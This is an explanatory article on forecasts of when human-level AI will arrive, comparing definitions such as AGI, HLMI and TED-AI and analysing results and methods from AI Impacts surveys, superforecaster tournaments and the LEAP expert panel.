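# Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive: why they disagree, how they enter risk estimates, and how reliable they are

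## What does a date for human-level AI refer to?

Forecasts of human-level AI, often called AI timelines, are estimates of when machines will match or surpass people at most or all of the work people do. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and builders of quantitative models publish them. Governments, companies and people who study the risks of AI use them to judge how soon they need to be ready. The event has no precedent, so forecasters cannot work out an average from past cases, and they have developed several quite different ways of estimating a date.

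Current forecasts differ widely. In an April and May 2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Six months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

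Part of that 23-year gap exists because the forecasts are about different events. The panel's AGI is a product on sale that outperforms most professionals in every desk job. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to be good at only one job, AI research, and could exist entirely inside the company that built it. But a good deal of real disagreement would remain even if the definitions matched. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to the panel's AGI, will arrive before 2028.

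### The events that forecasters date

AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions from the forecasting literature and the industry. The best-known wording comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". *AGI*, a short guide by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complex projects that take months.

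The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a more exact definition. An AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The institute asked when more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists, which could be somewhat later than when it first exists.

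Some definitions don't refer to the economy. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI's cognitive versatility and proficiency with those of a well-educated adult. It divides general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning and memory, and adapts psychometric tests to score models on each. A system could do badly in one of these domains and still be very valuable to an employer.

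Surveys of AI researchers mostly use two other terms. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions exclude work where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both tell respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to fill every occupation, or very nearly. A consistent forecaster would therefore put the two dates close together.

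Readers can easily miss the survey's instruction to consider feasibility and disregard economic deployment. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe full automation of labour as requiring such deployment.

The abbreviation HLMI has at least four meanings, so comparing "HLMI dates" across sources can mislead by years. The demanding version, in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, goes back at least to a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses a "human-level" variant, written for a 2019 survey, in which machines need to do only about 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An older variant, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, requires machines to do most professions at the level of a typical human. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will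 progress in 2026*, HLMI means better than humans at every cognitive task, with no mention of physical work or price.

Modellers who expect AI to speed up its own development divide the path into milestones. Those in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) include, in order, Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and superintelligence. Automated Coder is the full automation of coding. An SAR exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. TED-AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, expects TED-AI to follow SAR quickly in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), because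 a company with an SAR would use it to build better AI. Mowshowitz adds that people also use "timelines" for the wait until AI changes the physical world, until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome, or until everyone is dead.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean the automation of a substantial share of cognitive labour, or a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which even a highly capable system would not cause if nobody used it.

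The philosopher Joe Carlsmith coined "APS system" for an argument about AI that seeks power. The letters stand for advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans towards objectives using a model of the world, and that model is accurate enough to predict what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. Its capabilities need not be broad, so an APS system could arrive well before HLMI. A machine could also in principle do most paid work without pursuing goals of its own, and so without being an APS system.

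The table lists the targets roughly from narrowest to broadest, except for the last two rows, which do not belong on the same scale.

| Target | Range of work | Physical work | Cost | Must it be on sale or in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | AI research | No | No fixed limit | No |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Most valuable work | Unclear | No limit | No |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | All desk occupations | No | Up to five times human cost | On sale |
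| TED-AI | Virtually all expert tasks | No | No fixed limit | No |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Yes | Below human cost | No |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Yes | Below human cost | No |
| APS system | Some tasks that confer power | Not needed | No fixed limit | No |
| Transformative AI | Whatever changes the world enough | Not specified | Not specified | In practice, yes |

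Suppose that in 2030 a company sells an AI that works only through a computer. It is better than the leading lawyers, engineers and economists at everything they do on a screen, but costs three times as much. This is TED-AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel should agree that it is AGI. It is not HLMI, both because it costs more than the people it would replace and because it cannot install the electrical wiring in a new house, one of the tasks Grace and colleagues asked about. Full automation of labour has not arrived either, as long as electricians have work that no machine could do. If the company kept the same system for its own use, it would no longer count as AGI under the panel's definition.

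### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that can be confused when a forecast gives a single date. First, some AI system has the capability, probably inside the company that developed the system. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the capability has large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

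Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both can be right, because the researcher's forecast is about when a laboratory will have a system that meets the definition, and employment won't change until firms buy the system, regulators allow it and managers reorganise work around it. The forecasts conflict only if the economist also thinks the capability will be missing in 2030, or if the researcher expects jobs to disappear almost at once.

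Fifteen years would not be a long lag by historical standards. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But software spreads faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. The past lags show that the stages can happen decades apart, but they are weak evidence of how long the gap will be for AI.

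Which stage matters depends on who is asking. A security official has reason to watch for the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used. A labour ministry can reasonably follow the third.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster does not name one year. A timeline in the strict sense is a probability distribution over the date of the event, and the usual way to present it is as a cumulative distribution. If T is the date of arrival, the cumulative distribution gives, for each year t, the probability that T is no later than t:

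F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

The curve can only rise or stay level over time. Three points on it summarise a forecast fairly well: the years by which the forecaster thinks there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the event will have happened. The 50% point is the median. A headline such as "AGI by 2040" nearly always gives only the median, so readers can't tell whether the forecaster would also have found 2030 or 2080 plausible.

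The median is not the most likely year. Take a forecaster who thinks that from the start of 2027 onwards, every year in which the event has not yet happened carries a 5% chance of it. The probability that it has happened within n years is then

F(n) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, because the event can happen in a later year only if it has not happened in any earlier year. But the cumulative probability does not pass 10% until 2029, 50% until 2040 and 90% until 2071. Someone can therefore say without contradiction that 2027 is the most likely year and that the event will probably not happen before 2040.

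*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI appears in 2027, and many readers took that year for the authors' central estimate. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The median tends to be later than the mode in such forecasts because the event could be delayed by decades but cannot come earlier than now. In an exchange with readers about its model, the AI Futures Project gave a more specific reason, that growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers slows the further ahead one projects, which lengthens the distribution's late tail.

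A date may also be conditional on AGI arriving within some period. The expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI comes before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. A single forecaster who held both views would give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) and would reach 50% only some years later.

### Where the probabilities come from

Many of these distributions begin with elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or dates from knowledgeable people. Researchers fix a definition, choose whom to ask and request numerical answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and asked the other half for the probability of the event by certain fixed years. Each person supplied three points, to which the researchers fitted the cumulative curve of a gamma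 distribution. They then averaged the curves of all the respondents. Gamma distributions have a long right tail whatever the answers, so some of the result's skew toward later dates comes from the choice of curve.

The forecasting traditions draw on different sources. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, questions people who publish research on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asks mixed panels that include economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record on short-range questions. Platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions from many volunteers and score them for accuracy, while prediction markets let people bet. Economists ask how AI would show up in models of growth and automation. Other forecasters estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, often by analogy with the brain, and project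 when developers will have that much. Others use historical base rates. They treat human-level AI as one more ambitious research goal or major technology and ask how often such things have arrived. The newest approach extends a trend in measured performance, such as the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Most of these methods date the first appearance of a capability, and few date its spread or its effects.

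## What do surveys of AI researchers say, and how far does the answer depend on the question?

Since 2009, about a dozen surveys have asked AI experts when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the longest series, in which one group asked almost identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group writes individually to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues, mostly conferences.

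The table gives the main results of five surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the earliest, *Forecasting AI Progress* covers the 2019 survey, and the other three belong to the AI Impacts series. The last two columns give the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by | Full automation of labour, 50% chance by |
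|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 | – |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI) | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | About 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | As in 2016 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | As in 2016 | 2047 | 2116 |

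Researchers have since given newer dates. Over 1,000 of them answered the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts released in September 2026. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, but this finding gives no date.

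Only the AI Impacts rows are directly comparable. The 2012–13 survey used a less demanding definition of human-level AI, and some of its respondents came from AGI conferences, where people probably took the idea more seriously than most researchers did. Its earlier forecast date is therefore weak evidence that researchers went on to expect human-level AI later.

In the AI Impacts series, the HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The group had also widened its pool from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so researchers probably did change their minds.

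Respondents changed their forecasts much less for particular tasks. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the 50% date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also used in 2016, 15 had later dates than in 2016, although the HLMI date was 14 years earlier. Some of the later dates were unavoidable, because Grace and colleagues kept tasks that AI could arguably do already, and a respondent in 2023 cannot forecast that something will become feasible in 2020. Even so, respondents don't seem to have reached their HLMI dates by adding up the tasks that remained.

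Grace and colleagues also asked about AI vastly better than humans at all professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would exist within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within 30 years. Modellers who expect AI to speed up its own development forecast much faster progress.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts asks for dates in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, people fill in years for given probabilities, and in the fixed-years framing, they fill in probabilities for given periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts randomly assigns each person one framing for the whole survey.

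The two halves differed by more than chance would explain, although someone with a settled timeline would describe the same curve either way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and listed the answers before any processing. When the survey fixed the probabilities, the median respondent expected a 10% chance of HLMI in 5 years and a 50% chance in 20. When it fixed the years, the median respondent gave 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40, which is twice as long in both cases.

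The same factor of two remains after processing. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities half and after 34 years in the fixed-years half, which correspond to 2040 and 2057. A gap also appears in the answers about automating the job of a retail salesperson. The median respondent in the fixed-years half gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities half put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

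One possible explanation for the difference is that a form listing 10, 20 and 40 years makes 40 years seem an ordinary time to wait, while people given an empty box tend to write a small round number. Nobody has shown which version gives the better forecast, and Grace and colleagues, who say they do not know, give the two equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two groups who gave quite different answers.

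The effect matters less for comparisons over time, because AI Impacts used both versions in every survey and the distortion should be roughly the same each year. In 2023, even the half that gave later dates expected to wait 34 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, compared with 37 years for the two halves combined in 2022. The finding that researchers moved their dates earlier is therefore more reliable than any of the dates.

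### Every task or every occupation

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes a much bigger difference. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. The 10% dates were 2027 and 2037, respectively.

Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should nearly coincide, and it is hard to find a consistent set of beliefs that would produce both results. Full automation might even come slightly before HLMI, since some human tasks belong to no paid job.

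A little probability theory shows how odd the combined answer is. Let H be the event that HLMI exists by some year and L the event that full automation is feasible by the same year. Then

P(H and not L) ≥ P(H) − P(L)

The survey put the probability of HLMI by 2051 above 50%, while Adamczewski's recalculation puts the probability of full automation by then at 20%. Anyone who accepted both figures would have to give at least a 30% chance to a strange situation in 2051, in which machines outperform people at every task but cannot do some occupation.

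The two forecasts came from different groups of respondents, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for full automation. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have had much the same opinions, and a 69-year gap is far too large to be due to chance. Curve fitting didn't create the gap either, since it also appears in the raw answers. In the fixed-probabilities answers, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. In the fixed-years answers, the median probability at 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

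Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they list several candidates. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but this would explain much of the gap only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely. Another candidate is the order of the questions. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, they gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs. The HLMI question did not include these steps.

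Respondents may also have read the questions in ways the authors did not intend. They may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite being told to consider feasibility. The first explanation fits poorly with another result. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences. Many seem to have expected jobs like their own to outlast jobs that need manual skill.

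Sarma and colleagues make the gap look less puzzling than it is because they describe HLMI in the older, less demanding wording. It would not be surprising if machines met that standard decades before they could fill every occupation, but the 2023 survey compared every task with every occupation.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a third date indirectly. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level during their time in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for full automation. This lends the earlier date some support, but the projection covers only the areas in which respondents worked, and human-level AI would need every area to reach human level.

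Adamczewski found evidence that other writers report the HLMI result, 2047, far more often than the result for full automation. Anyone who quotes 2047 alone as the opinion of AI researchers leaves out a later answer from the same population.

### From three answers to a published curve

The gamma distribution that Grace and colleagues fit to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. Its cumulative form is

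F(t) = 1/(Γ(k)·θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where t is the number of years from the survey and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. The computer looks for the k and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the respondent's three points, measured by the sum of the squared differences in probability.

Take a respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These are the median answers in the fixed-probabilities half in 2023. The computer then has to minimise

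(0.10 − F(5))² + (0.50 − F(20))² + (0.90 − F(50))²

The best fit is at about k = 1.6 and θ = 15.5 years. That curve gives 9.4% at 5 years, 50.3% at 20 and 89.5% at 50, all within one percentage point of the respondent's answers. It also implies probabilities that the respondent never gave, such as a 59% chance of HLMI by 2047, 24 years after the survey.

Other people's answers fit less well. A curve with two adjustable numbers can always pass through two points, but it may miss the third by a wide margin. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives it 99.98%. The curve thus cuts the chance that the event takes longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. Grace and colleagues' method counts this as a small error because the two probabilities differ by only ten percentage points.

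Grace and colleagues then average the individual curves year by year:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%. Suppose the respondent above, who gave 59% by 2047, is one of three, and the other two gave 11% and 2%. The average for 2047 is 24%, although two of the three gave much lower probabilities. The median is 11%.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would not work, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. Among the half of respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

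### Which choices move the date?

In this calculation, Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's three points, and used the median of the probabilities instead of their average. Adamczewski also merged the HLMI and full-automation answers into a single forecast, reasoning that both questions are about machines outperforming people at everything. The table compares the result with the two curves from the original method. Adamczewski's recalculation puts the 50% date for full automation at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

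| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, with Adamczewski's changes | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Together, the three changes move the 50% date from 2047 on the HLMI curve to 2073. Almost all of the shift comes from merging the two questions and using the median. Adamczewski rates the effect of the choice of curve on the combined result as minimal, even though some individual fits are bad.

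Using the median instead of the average matters because opinion is so lopsided. A minority who think HLMI is very close can pull the average up to 20% at an early date, and a minority who think it will take centuries can keep the average below 80% for a long time. Both groups have little effect on the median. On every milestone Adamczewski checked, the median reaches low probabilities later than the average and high probabilities sooner, so it gives a narrower range of dates. This is why the merged forecast reaches a 20% probability 17 years later than the original HLMI curve but reaches 80% seven years sooner.

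An analyst can move the headline date from 2047 to 2073 without changing any survey answers, but the merged date is not a correction of the earlier one. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the average. If the two questions refer to different things, merging them hides a disagreement that readers need to know about.

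Adamczewski is much more confident about another recommendation, to show how widely the respondents disagree. In the merged forecast, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. For full automation by 2080 and by 2100, many respondents gave a probability close to zero and many others gave a probability close to one. The 50% date near the start of the next century comes from averaging these two groups, and few respondents would have picked it themselves.

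The respondents don't seem to realise how much their forecasts differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% answered "A lot".

### Objections to the surveys

Critics often complain that too few people answer these surveys. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and 15% responded. AI Impacts replies that this is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a recent survey of AI researchers of a similar size had a rate of 4%. This is a fair defence of how the survey was run, but it doesn't show that the people who didn't answer agree with those who did. If half of a 15% sample expect HLMI before some year, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything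 from 7.5% to 92.5%.

The steps AI Impacts took to reduce bias are a better answer. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about AI risk. The group paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit partway because they objected to the questions.

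AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who had not replied, to see how they differed from those who had. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for this would make the forecast date slightly earlier. The group cannot measure whether, among otherwise similar people, those who expect HLMI soon are more inclined to respond. Its most persuasive check compared people who had thought a little or very little about smarter-than-human machines with the whole sample, and found the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster. This is reassuring about the risk figures, but the check did not cover forecasts of when HLMI will arrive.

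Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, because such people are more likely to have joined it. The surveys might then give dates that are too early even if every researcher replied.

Another objection is that AI researchers have no particular skill at forecasting. Grace and colleagues accept this and add that their respondents may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress. AI Impacts goes further, listing the "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions of experts as a serious weakness. It also points out that the predictions vary so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, even if their average is accurate.

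Its defence is that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it already relies on some view of the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. This is a good reason to run the surveys and to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within a few decades, but a poor reason to prefer 2047 to 2040 or 2057.

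A final criticism is that respondents give each answer little thought. The survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many topics besides timing. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts replies that it tested the questions beforehand by having people talk through their reasoning aloud, and that it asks about important topics in several ways to reveal sensitivity to wording. The answers do vary with wording, in the pattern one would expect if many respondents had no date in mind until they saw the survey. AI Impacts recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates, and says it is often better to study the underlying issues more thoroughly than to act on the exact figures.

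## What do superforecasters, economists and mixed panels expect?

The AI Impacts survey takes AI researchers about 15 minutes to answer, and it doesn't select them for forecasting skill. Other projects have tried to improve on one point or the other. Some recruit people with a record of accurate forecasts, some pay specialists to spend hours on a questionnaire, and one website lets volunteers revise a public forecast for years. Their results still disagree, with medians ranging from about 2028 to 2060.

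### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked in teams and went through four stages of deliberation. The institute designed the incentives to reward both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

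Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline results with the institute, reports two questions relevant to AGI. One asked participants when the first publicly known "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a single system able to pass four tests. It had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a person. It also had to answer questions well across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster gave 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The median AI domain expert gave 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100.

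The other question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a certain year that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, and domain experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%. Only five domain experts answered this question and nine answered the one about the four tests, so two or three different respondents could have changed the experts' figures a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute will soon be able to score the 2030 forecasts, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

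The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on how AGI was defined. A follow-up survey that the institute ran between November 2022 and February 2023 defined it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median forecast among 78 superforecasters was a 13% chance by 2070. Yet the 30 or so who had earlier forecast when a system would pass all four tests gave it an even chance by 2060. The follow-up offered no reward for accuracy and involved no teamwork, which may explain some of the difference. But many superforecasters probably also believed that a machine could pass all four tests and still be far from replacing workers. They thought explosive growth even less likely, giving a median 3.8% chance that world output would rise more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070.

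In the teams' written summaries, forecasters with early dates extrapolated from the progress of the previous year or two, and some accepted the hypothesis that AGI needs more computing power and data but no new theoretical breakthrough. Those with late dates looked further back, to some 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had repeatedly been wrong. Several teams also cited other forecasts, including the AI Impacts survey and the volunteer predictions on Metaculus, so the tournament's dates are not fully independent of those sources.

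Other forecasters with excellent records expected AGI much sooner. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team that had followed AI closely, gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a highly able person with access to experts. Samotsvety had seen ChatGPT, and its forecast did not depend on Bostrom's opinion, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap between 1% and 31%. Forecasters with good records on short-range political questions can evidently still disagree widely about AI, and a good record has not guaranteed accuracy. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most.

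### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The median date of 2050 for AGI comes from the institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys meant to map the full range of expert and public views. When introduced, the panel had 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists give written reasons for their forecasts, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three survey waves.

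Policy specialists make up about a third of the experts, so LEAP's "median expert" is not the median AI scientist. This may have only a modest effect on the forecasts. In the first three waves, the institute found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons between professions (8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists on the panel were not systematically more sceptical than people who work at AI companies.

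In the eighth wave, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming AGI does arrive before then, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

In 2022 superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than domain experts did. By 2026 they expected AGI in 2047, three years earlier than LEAP's experts. The definitions and the experts had both changed, and the 2047 date excludes futures in which AGI arrives after 2100, so the two dates don't show that superforecasters moved their forecast by 13 years. Still, superforecasters no longer stand out as the cautious group. In the same wave they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with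 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. As recently as the late-2025 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the two groups mostly agreed, but that experts tended to predict more progress where they differed.

LEAP has also asked the same panelists twice to forecast AI's impact, by assigning probabilities to the levels of Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". On this scale, electricity is a level 8 technology, agriculture a level 9 and the rise of humans a level 10. In spring 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at level 8, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10. Over nine months, the mean expected level rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters. These shifts are modest on a ten-level scale, and 74% of participants stayed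 within one level of their earlier forecast.

The impact forecasts are hard to reconcile with the AGI dates. Experts on average give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture, a threshold close to the definition of transformative AI. But the median expert gives only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. Some of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median, since a few very high forecasts can raise an average. If that doesn't explain the whole gap, many panelists must either think AI could transform the world before it can do nearly all desk work or not have compared their two answers.

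The institute's account of the eighth wave also contains two definitions of AGI. In the main text, the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile. A footnote describes the target as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI better than 95% of lawyers but worse than the best one would meet only the first definition.

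The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, which covered cybercrime, authoritarianism and catastrophic risk but did not update the dates. The median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. The institute planned to cover AI's benefits in the next wave.

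### Forecasting what a panel will say

To score forecasts, the institute needs a way to decide whether AGI has arrived. There may be no accepted test in 2040, so it asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Each answer therefore combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument over whether it counts, should answer 2050. But the institute planned LEAP as a three-year project, so there will be no panel to vote at mid-century unless somebody extends the project or reconvenes its members.

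An earlier question of this kind caused confusion. In its 2025 report, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid one. But panelists had been asked to estimate what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the mismatch, and the pseudonymous writer titotal then explained why it mattered in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A predicted share of votes is not a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

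Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress. Let a be the share of the panel that the expert thinks would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share that would choose it anyway if progress is slower. The share the expert should expect is

s = p·a + (1 − p)·b

If p = 23%, a = 90% and b = 20%, numbers titotal uses in a similar example, then s is 36%. This is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. If the rule penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. Neither answer equals the expert's real probability of 23%.

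If panelists answered the question as the institute wrote it, and shared those assumptions about a and b, a reported share of 23% would correspond to a probability of about 4%, or about 16% if b were 10%. But many panelists probably gave a plain probability instead, and nobody can now tell which ones did. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it description of the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

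The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, defended the general approach. He argued that a panel's collective judgement deserves more trust than any one member's, and that a forecaster can usefully predict it even when a stubborn colleague's vote is already known. Karger also objected that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it concerned one question out of 18. But that question was one of the few about AI progress in general. The institute could have avoided the problem by asking people directly for their own probability and adding a question about the panel for scoring.

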